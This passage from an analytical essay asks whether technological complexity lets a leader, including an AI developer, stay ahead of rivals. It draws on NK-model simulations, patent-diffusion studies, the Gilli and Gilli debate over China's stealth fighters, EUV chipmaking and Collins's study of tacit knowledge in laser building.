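A rival needs only a design that works about as well as the leader's, whereas Rivkin's intractability result concerns finding the best possible one. A rugged landscape has many peaks, so the rival doesn't have to reach the same one as the leader. It can also start its own search from pieces of the leader's design.

*How Much to Copy?* (Csaszar and Siggelkow, 2010) simulated five firms, each making 12 decisions. Each firm improved its design one decision at a time until no single change would make it better. It then copied some decisions from the best-performing firm and began improving again. The paper varied how many decisions a firm copied and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

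When each decision depended on only two others, copying more decisions raised performance over the first ten periods, but copying more than eight of the 12 made little difference. The firm could work out the rest by itself. Errors and omissions do much less harm if the copier can repair them this way.

When each decision depended on ten others, a firm that copied three decisions was worse off after ten periods than one that copied nothing, because the copied decisions clashed with its existing design. Copying ten decisions worked best. This is one way complexity could limit copying, as in the models where a follower falls behind permanently.

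After 100 periods, however, copying an intermediate number of decisions gave the best results. The clash had forced the firm off its local peak, and over time it found better designs than it would have by staying put or copying the leader exactly. This helps followers in a slow-moving industry. But AI changes quickly, and the leader may have moved on before a follower recovers from the disruption, so the short-run result is probably more relevant.

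Followers also need to be in a similar position to the leader. When only four of the 12 decisions worked the same way for different firms, copying even a little made performance worse in the short run, because the leader's practices didn't fit the copier's circumstances.

Even a rival that can't see inside the leader's product learns that such a product is possible. The blade maker that scored 0.5 might reasonably have concluded that no better blade existed, because every change it tried made its blade worse. Once a competitor sells a blade that scores 0.8, the firm knows that it should keep looking and that it may have to change several things at once. Knowing details of the leader's design helps far more. If a rival learns 80 of the leader's 100 decisions, it has about a million combinations left to search instead of more than 10^30.

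The rival can also test its copy and correct the mistakes. In the worst case for a copier, every decision depends on every other, and a copy of 100 decisions with a single mistake may perform no better than a random design. The rival can still find the mistake by reversing each decision in turn, which takes at most 100 tests. If there are two mistakes, correcting only one brings no reliable improvement, so the rival has to try all 4,950 pairs of decisions. If the rival copies each decision with 99% accuracy, 92% of copies contain no more than two mistakes, so about 5,000 tests would usually be enough.

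Whether 5,000 tests is a lot depends on the technology. A programmer can run that many automatic checks in an afternoon, but an engine maker that has to cast a new blade and run it for weeks might not manage the first hundred. The number of possible tests also climbs quickly as designs get larger. A copy of 300 decisions at the same accuracy contains three mistakes on average, and there are about 4.5 million possibilities for which three decisions are wrong. How fast a rival can copy a complex technology may therefore depend as much on how easily it can run tests as on how much it knows about the leader.

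All of these results come from simulations or simple arithmetic, and the NK model makes copying look too hard in one way and too easy in another. It makes copying look too hard because it draws the contributions at random, so there is no underlying reason why two choices clash. A metallurgist who understands why a coating peels off a certain alloy can rule out thousands of combinations without testing them. The model makes copying look too easy because it gives the rival a complete list of the decisions and the options for each. A real blade maker might not know that the mould's cooling rate matters, and so would not think to change it.

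## Do harder technologies spread more slowly between firms and countries?

Rivkin's simulations predict that the originator of a technology has the greatest advantage over its rivals when the technology is moderately complex. *Complexity, networks and knowledge flow* (Sorenson, Rivkin and Fleming, 2006) looks for this pattern in American patents. Patents usually cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations roughly record who has used whose ideas. The paper compares how often inventors close to an idea's source used it with how often more distant inventors did. Inventors counted as close if they had worked with the originator, had the same employer or lived in the same area.

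They measured complexity as interdependence. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow technical subclasses, and a patent often combines several of them. They treated a subclass that inventors had already combined with many others as easy to fit into new designs, and one combined with only a few as strongly dependent on those few.

Being close to an idea's originator helped most when the idea was moderately complex, as the simulations predicted. Distant inventors could work out whatever they had missed about a simple idea, while even people close to the originator struggled to build on a very complex one.

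This is fairly good evidence that the simulations describe something real, although the measure of complexity is indirect. When inventors rarely combine two subclasses, it may be because nobody wants the result rather than because the combination is hard to get right. The study also compares citations, not delays, so it doesn't show whether a distant rival falls three months or ten years behind. And a company can't fully control how close its rivals are, because an engineer who leaves for a rival brings that rival closer.

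Complex ideas also seem to stay in particular places. *The Geography of Complex Knowledge* (Balland and Rigby, 2017) analysed more than two million US patents from 1975 to 2010, covering 366 metropolitan areas and 438 technology classes. Its index gives a technology a high score if few cities specialise in it, and a higher score if those cities also specialise in other rare technologies. The index doesn't measure interdependence. Most of the top-scoring classes were in computing and electronics. From 2001 to 2010, the ten highest-ranked cities specialised in an average of 8.1 of the ten most complex classes, compared with 4.8 for cities ranked 21st to 30th.

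Those figures can't show that complexity causes clustering, because the complexity index is partly based on clustering. A technology that only a few cities pursue for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as a nearby military base, would also get a high complexity score.

Balland and Rigby's analysis of citations is more useful because it follows ideas after they are patented. They took patents from 1980, 1990 and 2000 and found the patents that cited them over the next five years, excluding self-citations by inventors and companies. They matched each citation with ten patents from the same years that didn't cite the original group. With ten more points of complexity on a 100-point scale, a citation was about 13% more likely when both inventors lived in the same metropolitan area, but only 0.2% more likely when they lived in different areas.

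In the paper's estimates, distant inventors cite complex and simple patents about equally often, while nearby inventors cite complex patents more. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that distant inventors are less likely to cite complex patents than simple ones. Complexity still leaves distant rivals at a relative disadvantage, but it doesn't protect a leader from rivals in its own city, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

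### Making the product

A rival that understands a patented idea may still be unable to manufacture the product. Zander and Kogut (1995), in *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, used Swedish innovations to study how quickly companies transferred the ability to make a new product, for example to a factory in another country, and how quickly competitors imitated it. They suspected that knowledge that is easy to pass on within a company might be just as easy for a competitor to pick up.

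Companies transferred knowledge internally faster when they had codified it, for example in manuals or software, and when workers could easily learn it. How quickly competitors imitated a product depended mainly on other factors: how much they already knew about the manufacturing processes, and whether the innovator kept improving the product or the way it was made.

Zander and Kogut did not single out complexity as an influence on either transfer or imitation. This is weak evidence against the first premise of the argument for a persistent lead, that more complex technologies take longer to copy. In a related paper, Kogut and Zander (2003) measured complexity, codification and ease of teaching for 35 Swedish innovations and 82 transfers, and a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. Codification and ease of teaching stood out in that paper too. When a technology was hard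 to write down or teach, companies were more likely to transfer it to a wholly owned subsidiary than to an outside partner.

The result about continual improvement fits the model of leaders and followers, in which the leader stays ahead because its research is faster. When a company improves its product every year, a copy of last year's version is worth less, even if the product is simple.

### How long rivals take to copy

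Complexity can lengthen a lead only if it slows copying more than inventing. The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Schwartz and Wagner compared the two in a 1981 study of 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on detailed estimates from the innovating firm.

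Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that imitators spent on average 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long. The costs included everything from applied research to starting up production and marketing, as well as inventing around any patent. Copying therefore saved less money and time than people might expect if they think it only means taking a product apart.

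Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half of the products, the imitator's costs were either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copy was no better than the original. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's superior know-how, gained from long, specialised experience with related products and processes. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals can't easily get it, at least for a while.

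Those expensive cases seem to fit the first premise, but the study didn't measure complexity, so it can't show that the hardest products to copy were also the most complex. An innovator might have superior know-how about a fairly simple process that it has run for 20 years.

Prescription drugs can be much harder to discover than to copy. Without patents, rivals could often work out the composition of a new drug and start making it quickly and cheaply. The firms estimated that patents typically raised the cost of copying a drug by about 30%, compared with 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. Even so, rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years of their introduction.

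An imitator that takes 70% as long as the innovator may still be years behind, depending on when it starts. Suppose an innovator spends a year on research, decides to develop a product and launches it four years later. An imitator that starts on launch day and needs 70% of the innovator's five years will be ready three and a half years after the launch. If it instead hears about the project 15 months after the decision and starts immediately, it will be ready only nine months after the launch.

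Rivals tend to hear about new projects early. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year. The nine-month delay in the example is still probably too optimistic, because a rival that has only heard about a project can't examine the finished product and may need more than 70% of the innovator's time. A firm can also know exactly what its competitor is making and still fail to make it.

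Copying has also become much faster over the long run. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the commercial introduction of 46 major product innovations in the United States and the entry of competitors. The first company had the market to itself for an average of almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century, but only 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

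Agarwal and Gort attribute this mainly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first company's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped by making entry more attractive.

The fall is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact numbers are less certain. The study covers 46 products over a century, so each period's average is based on only a few cases, and a single product that went unchallenged for decades could raise it a lot. The study also counts a competitor as having entered the market even if its product is much worse than the original. The equivalent for AI would be the time until a second company sells a similar kind of model, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to match the best one.

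Mansfield also found that industries whose products were easy and cheap to imitate tended to be less concentrated, with the largest firms holding a smaller share of the market. The relationship was quite close, but his data were limited. If copying stays cheap in AI and the same pattern holds, several competing developers would be more likely than one dominant company.

### When technologies reach other countries

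Economists have also studied how technologies spread between countries over the past two centuries, but they measured the use of a technology, not the ability to make it. For example, Spain had about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, so its use lagged by 13 years. Spain could have closed that lag solely by importing computers.

A country can be behind because a technology arrived late or because people use little of it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, separated the two by comparing adoption curves, which plot the use of a technology over time. The curves for different countries have roughly the same shape but are shifted sideways and up or down. The sideways shift gives the adoption lag, which is how long the technology took to arrive after its invention. The vertical shift gives the intensity of adoption.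 A country that gets telephones 30 years late but then uses them as heavily as anyone else has a long lag and high intensity. If telephones arrive immediately but only government offices ever get them, the lag is short and the intensity is low.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) had earlier estimated only the lags. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), has since added newer digital technologies and sustainable energy sources. The table compares both papers' results with Comin and Mestieri's, as quoted in the blog post *technologies and their diffusion* (2018).

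| Analysis | Technologies | Countries | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years | Not estimated separately |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years | Non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level |
| WIPO paper | 31 | 139 | 41 years | Developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones |

Comin and Hobijn found that countries had adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, and the WIPO paper also finds that adoption lags have declined. The small differences between the averages above don't show this trend, because each average covers two centuries and the lists of technologies differ. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measures how quickly countries' levels of use were converging. The average rate was 4% a year, enough to halve a gap in about 17 years.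 Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

Comin and Mestieri found that the delay before new technologies reached poorer countries had moved closer to the delay in richer ones, but the gap in how intensively they used those technologies had widened. The gap in use may now be closing too, according to the commentary on a chart covering 1750 to 2025, *Average number of years to adopt selected technologies by year of invention*.

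The complexity inside a product may not slow its adoption at all, though users do have more trouble when a technology complicates their own work. Mansfield lists new kinds of knowledge, new types of behaviour and the need to coordinate several organisations among the things that slow adoption. But he could explain much of the variation in how fast firms adopted new techniques without any measure of complexity. He used the technique's profitability, the investment it required, and the number, size and research spending of the firms in the industry.

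Mansfield also describes evidence that technology was crossing borders faster than before in a sample of chemical, semiconductor and pharmaceutical innovations, even with other factors held constant. Semiconductors were a complex technology. Mansfield also reports that countries that spent heavily on research in an industry tended to start making its new products sooner, even if someone else had invented them.

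Some of the faster transfer took place within companies. About 27% of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries between 1960 and 1968 were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978. Such transfers can bring a country closer to the leading country without helping any rival company, because the subsidiary belongs to the innovator.

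### More complex technologies, shorter lags

Technologies have generally become more complex since 1900. A modern car contains most of the mechanical systems of an early one, plus dozens of computers that have to work with them. Yet competitors now arrive ten times sooner, which may seem odd if complexity slows copying.

One explanation is that the first premise is false. Another is that complexity does slow copying, but other changes have more than made up for it. Suppose that growing complexity alone had doubled the time before competitors entered a market, from 33 years to 66. Other changes would then have had to cut that time by a factor of about 19, to 3.4 years. Agarwal and Gort's data can't rule this out, because they show only the combined effect.

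Those other changes plausibly include easier movement of knowledge and skills and larger markets, both of which Agarwal and Gort point to. Rivals have also become more capable. Benhabib and Spiegel estimate that the schooling a country needed to catch up with the United States rose between 1960 and 1995, but that most countries below this threshold passed it because their schooling rose faster. Similarly, an engine may be harder to copy now than in 1920, but a firm with thousands of engineers and good simulation software may still copy it sooner.

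Modular design may also have made entry faster. A company can start selling personal computers without being able to make a processor, because it can buy one. It would count as a new competitor in studies of market entry, even though the most difficult part of its product came from one of a few specialist firms. Entry can therefore get faster while the ability to make the most complex parts stays concentrated. American patents are consistent with this. The most complex inventions have become steadily more concentrated in large cities since at least 1850, while the least complex technologies have become less concentrated since the 1970s.

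Faster technological progress could also have shortened the lags without making copying any easier, but it probably explains only a small part of the fall. In the Nelson–Phelps example, the lag shrank by only about a fifth when the best available technology grew five times as fast. The lag in that model is a different measure from the time until a competitor enters, but only an extreme acceleration would produce a fall close to tenfold.

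The historical record doesn't refute the first premise, because the premise assumes that everything else stays the same, and over a century almost nothing did. A proper test would compare simple and complex products that appeared at about the same time and faced equally capable rivals. Sorenson and colleagues come closest to such a test. They found that complexity hindered the spread of ideas, though it could also hinder people close to the source.

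Technologies became more complex throughout the twentieth century, yet diffusion lags shrank. This is much harder to reconcile with the claim that growing complexity is enough to keep lags from shrinking. Someone who expects a persistent lead in AI therefore needs a reason to think that complexity will now grow faster than rivals' ability to deal with it, or that the forces that used to help rivals catch up will be weaker. The second is more plausible, because most of the products in these studies were ordinary commercial goods that companies were free to imitate. Some scholars argue that modern weapons, which governments try to keep from their rivals, have not followed the same trend.

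## Weapons, jet engines and chipmaking: complex technologies that states have tried to copy

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship that made every earlier one obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China was still trying to match it in 2019. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the difference is due to complexity, which has made advanced weapons harder to copy than they were a century ago, even though trade has spread technology around the world and hackers can steal whole designs.

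This is the strongest modern case that complexity protects a leader, and it goes against the trend for commercial products, which rivals learned to copy faster over the same period. Military technology scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli disputed a common view in international relations that a rising power can catch up cheaply by copying. Michael Horowitz, whom they cite, had written that specific military technologies weren't difficult to copy. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the argument in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2019).

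### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the newer F-35.

A machine with more parts has more ways for them to interfere with each other. There are about 45,000 possible pairs among 300 parts, and about 45 billion among 300,000. In a real aircraft, the parts in most of those pairs never affect each other, so the interactions that Gilli and Gilli describe are better evidence of complexity than the number of parts. The shape that hides a stealth aircraft from radar also makes it fly badly, so software has to correct its flight many times a second. Without that software, the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, couldn't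 even taxi in a straight line, so a rival that copied only the shape would have an aircraft that couldn't fly.

The parts also have to be more precise. A variation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a modern jet engine, whereas self-taught mechanics could build the engines of the 1900s in their own repair shops. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explained that even a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it.

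A country therefore needs the right laboratories, machine tools, test sites and skilled workers before it can make much use of a stolen design. Gilli and Gilli call this its absorptive capacity. Ordinary industry used to supply most of it. Rolls-Royce, for example, was a carmaker when it began making aircraft engines during the First World War, and it was delivering a reliable one within a year. Weapons makers now use such specialised tools and skills that even civilian shipyards and aircraft factories can offer them little help.

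Copying is also hard because no individual knows how to make the whole weapon, and much of what the workers know is tacit. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A spy or defector could therefore pass on only a small part of what an organisation knows.

### Germany's battleships and China's fighters

When Dreadnought appeared, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building its own warships. Its navy had known about the idea of a battleship armed entirely with big guns since 1903, but German yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the navy, had also obstructed German research on the turbines that gave the new ships their speed.

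Germany caught up anyway. By 1910–11, even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, some of them better than the British ones. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets, according to Gilli and Gilli. Hit rates also depend on crews and tactics, but these rates don't suggest that German equipment was far behind.

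China began work on its stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when its only experience of producing combat aircraft was with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It had far more access to foreign technology than Germany had. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, and spent about $22 billion on a combat aircraft engine between 2010 and 2015.

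The resulting fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli conclude that it was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines, which couldn't sustain fuel-efficient supersonic flight, known as supercruise. The engine China intended for it exploded in a ground test in 2015, and by 2018 engineers still hadn't found the main cause of the engine's problems.

Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany's three to five years with more than 20 for China, but they measure the two periods from different starting points. Germany's period starts when Dreadnought appeared, while China's starts with its own project, several years before the F-22 entered service. If both periods start when the leader's weapon entered service, China took 12 years to field the J-20 and still hadn't matched the F-22 after 14 years, which is at least about three times as long as Germany took.

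Copying the F-22 also took China roughly 20 years from the start of the project to an aircraft in service, about as long as the United States had taken to develop it. In Mansfield's study of commercial products, imitators took 70% as long as innovators on average. Gilli and Gilli estimate that each J-20 costs 14–20% less than an F-22, though their figures of $100–120 million and $143 million give a saving of 16–30%. Either saving is modest, and lower Chinese wages may account for some of it.

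The comparison's main weakness is that the followers were so different. Germany in 1906 was new to battleships but had some of the best steel and chemical companies in the world. China in the 1990s was behind in almost everything a fighter needs. Gilli and Gilli answer that China should have had the easier task because it had more money and better access to foreign technology. Its military spending rose by 920% between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's only doubled between 1890 and 1916. But they also argue that money can't replace experience. If so, China, which started with designs from the 1950s, would have been slow to copy even a much simpler modern fighter.

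Japan is a better comparison because it was a capable follower both times. In 1905 its navy relied mostly on British-built ships, yet by 1912–13 it had commissioned two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, Japan was a leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Its F-2 fighter, based on the American F-16C, was still no better than that plane and cost at least twice as much to produce. This supports Gilli and Gilli's argument well, although Japan's small production run probably explains part of the high cost.

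Even the country that first built a complex weapon can have trouble building it again. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force commissioned a study, which estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of what the original 194 aircraft had cost. Gilli and Gilli treat this as what a rival with all the leader's knowledge would pay to copy the aircraft. That seems too strong, since much of the money would go on rebuilding a closed production line. But the estimate is some evidence that a leader's advantage decays when it stops production.

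### Does the comparison hold up?

Robert Farley, a professor who writes about military technology, took the argument seriously. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019), he noted that it implied a growing advantage for whoever develops a weapon first, whereas most scholars thought that advantage was shrinking.

In a later column for The Diplomat, Farley objected that Dreadnought and the F-22 were different kinds of innovation, because Dreadnought combined existing technologies while stealth required cutting-edge research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun battleship before Britain, but built theirs more slowly. Farley suggested that guided bombs and missiles would be a better modern counterpart to Dreadnought, since their makers also combine existing technologies. He added that China seemed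 to have mastered these weapons more effectively than stealth.

Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that they wanted to explain how copying had changed over 150 years, not why some weapons are harder to copy than others in the same period. They wrote that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and that some of its technologies were very new. But the F-22 improved on earlier stealth aircraft such as the F-117, which looked about as big as a golf ball on radar. The F-22 looked about as big as a marble.

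This reply shows that the two innovations were more alike than Farley suggested, but it doesn't deal with his example of guided weapons. If China learned to make those fairly quickly, not all modern weapons are hard to copy. The argument may apply only to the most demanding ones, such as stealth fighters and attack submarines.

Farley also thought that the spread of many weapons, including cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, chemical weapons and even nuclear weapons, depends mainly on whether governments decide to acquire them. He added that the article left out export controls, patents and the legal arms trade. This omission matters for the argument about AI, because if China couldn't buy the tools and parts it needed, American and allied governments created some of the lag that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity.

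Analysts also disagreed about what counts as catching up. Farley noted that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. Gilli and Gilli replied in the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that being second may be worth comparatively little in this field, because a stealth aircraft competes directly with enemy radar. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its stealth. They also found the slow spread of stealth remarkable. A Soviet physicist published the theory of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, but 30 years after the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft arrived, no other country had fielded anything like the B-2.

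But a country doesn't need an equally good fighter to threaten the United States. Gady told the Gillis that a long-range anti-ship missile costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while the newest American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted that such weapons are often much cheaper than their targets. He replied that China is also building carriers, fighters and submarines, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought missiles were enough. That is a reasonable inference about what China wants, but missiles could still deny the United States much of the benefit of its lead.

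### Chinese fighters in 2026

The J-20 now seems to have the engines it lacked in 2019. National Security Journal's *F-35 vs J-20* credits it with a new engine, the WS-15, and credible supercruise. If that is right, China reached this level 14 to 21 years after the F-22 entered service. The article still favours the F-35 in single combat, but says the J-20 may be the better tool near Taiwan, where it would fight alongside China's other defences. 19FortyFive's *China’s J-20 Vs. America’s F-22 And F-35* describes the gap as narrowing rapidly but still important.

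Both articles are commentary, not test results, so they are weak evidence on how well the aircraft perform. They fit Gilli and Gilli's position, which was that copying would take a long time and cost a lot, not that China would never succeed. The F-22's basic design has changed little since 2005, so China's delay is closer to a catch-up time than to a calendar lag.

Some analysts now doubt that China's stealth fighters need to be as good as America's. 19FortyFive's *China’s J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don’t Have To Beat The F-22* (2026) argues that they don't, because China is building so many. A US Air Force analysis from the same month instead concluded that China puts too much weight on the technology itself, when American success has come from using stealth as one part of a larger air campaign, according to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons*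 (2026). On that view, China could copy the F-22 perfectly and still not match what the United States can do with it.

### The bomb, missiles and satellites

The lags were much shorter in the strategic races that Bostrom tabulated in *Superintelligence*, which included atomic and hydrogen bombs, satellites and missiles. The dates here mark each superpower's first successful test or launch.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
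|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

The hydrogen bomb figure understates the Soviet lag, because the Soviet Union's 1953 device had a less powerful design. The Soviet Union tested a bomb comparable to the American one in 1955, three years after the United States. The lead also shifted between the two countries, with the United States ahead in bombs and the Soviet Union ahead in missiles and satellites.

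Only some of these were cases of copying. Soviet spies obtained details of the American atomic bomb, but the United States was already working on its own satellites when the Soviet Union launched the first one. Two rivals that start at about the same time can finish close together even if neither learns from the other. Countries that started later took longer to get the atomic bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, 19 years after the United States.

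Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb could have been decisive. JoshuaFox suggested that the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more weapons. Lumifer thought this unlikely, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing most of its manufacturing capacity and much of its army to Germany in 1941–42. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found this hard. A company with a lead over its rivals would face the same difficulty with its own government.

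### Advanced chipmaking

Chipmaking is the clearest current example of a complex technology that rivals are struggling to copy. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips, including those used to train AI.

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. The previous generation of machines uses a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and EUV machines use 13.5. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. If the droplets, laser, mirrors and wafer are even slightly misaligned or mistimed, the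 pattern is useless.

ASML depends on other specialists for some of the hardest parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German firms. A rival would have to find or create equally good suppliers. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, make older types of lithography machine but never brought an EUV machine to market. A newcomer would also have to spend billions before its first sale, and only a handful of chipmakers buy the machines.

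The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has had to use older machines and print fine patterns in several passes. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an SMIC chip of the 7-nanometre generation. Taiwan's TSMC had begun mass-producing that generation in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

Five years may understate the difficulty, because TSMC had also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so SMIC had matched a process that didn't need the machine it couldn't buy. TSMC used EUV for its next generations, starting mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020 and 3 nanometres at the end of 2022. Printing in several passes also takes longer and tends to ruin more chips, so a company that is five years behind in the chips it can make can be further behind in how many it can make at a reasonable cost.

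As with stealth fighters, the lag reflects both complexity and government policy. If SMIC could buy EUV machines, it would probably be closer to TSMC, though it would still have to learn how to use them well. But the export ban works only because the machines are so hard to copy, and it would achieve very little if Chinese engineers could build their own in a year.

### Why some technologies spread faster than others

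The need for physical precision seems to make a technology much harder to copy. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet Union didn't have milling machines accurate enough to make them. It later bought such machines from Japan, which made the American lead disappear faster.

A network of suppliers can protect a leader in the same way, but it can also help a follower. China put Russian engines in its early J-20 prototypes, which let it test the aircraft years before its own engines were ready. But a supplier can refuse to sell, and buying a part doesn't teach the buyer how to make it. When China broke its licensing agreement with Russia and made its own version of the Su-27, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian aircraft.

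Problems like that are slow to fix because each test of an engine takes so long. Simulation is of limited help. Computers failed to predict a problem with the American F/A-18 fighter and were little help in solving it, so the manufacturer had to test extensively on the ground and in the air. Software can be just as slow to perfect when testing it means flying an aircraft. Gilli and Gilli blame flight-control software for several fatal accidents involving the J-15, China's carrier-based fighter. So AI isn't necessarily easy to copy just because it is software.

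Both superpowers made nuclear weapons and missiles a top priority, which surely helped them finish so close together. But making a technology a priority isn't always enough to catch up. According to Mauro Gilli, China had worked on jet engines for combat aircraft since the 1980s and, despite all its spending, still hadn't solved their main problems by 2019. Governments can buy laboratories and hire engineers in a few years, but the engineers then need time to make mistakes and learn from them.

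## Tacit knowledge: what cannot be learned from documents

Engineers who learn from their mistakes don't put everything they learn into a manual. Some of it remains tacit knowledge, which is skill that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. People pass it on mainly by working together. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who held that people can't fully explain such knowledge because it is part of their personal experience. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, give the example of a master spinner demonstrating a spinning machine. No manual could describe every movement of the spinner's hands, and the spinner may be unaware of some of them.

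People often use "tacit knowledge" more loosely, for anything that a rival can't find in a document. Know-how can be missing from documents for different reasons. Some skills, like keeping a bicycle upright, are impossible to put into words. Other details would fit in a sentence, but nobody has written them down, often because nobody has noticed that they matter. And sometimes the owner keeps the know-how secret. Secret know-how isn't strictly tacit, since the owner may have a complete written description of it.

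How long a lead lasts depends on whether it is protected by an unrecorded detail, a secret, or a skill that nobody can put into words. An unrecorded detail stops protecting the leader once someone notices it and writes it down, which economists call codification. A spy can steal a secret, or an employee can reveal it. Only the skill resists both codification and theft. A rival has to learn it from someone who has it or develop it through practice.

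### Building a laser from published papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how British laboratories learned to build one. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded. It was also fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

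By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory to name others. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come.

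Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did so by visiting or phoning a laboratory that already could, or by taking on people from it. Long-term moves of staff made up four of the 12 links he traced between laboratories. Many attempts still failed after a visit, and the laboratory had to visit or phone again. One British group, which started too late to be among the seven, built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

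Some of these failures came from details that even the successful laboratories hadn't noticed. One laser worked only because of an electrical property of its transformer, which everyone thought insignificant at the time. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One group found these electrodes impossible to make. A second British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that the first group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

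Scientists also held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that the work succeeded, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Another scientist said he always told the truth but not the whole truth. Visitors could ask whatever they liked, but often didn't know what to ask.

Collins argued that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate. His clearest example comes from algebra, where a teacher can write down the steps for solving an equation but not a complete list of the rules for using the symbol x. Most of his laser examples, however, look more like unnoticed details and secrets, which a later author could write down. A more recent article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. But an American laboratory that set out to build a laser from this article began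 by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

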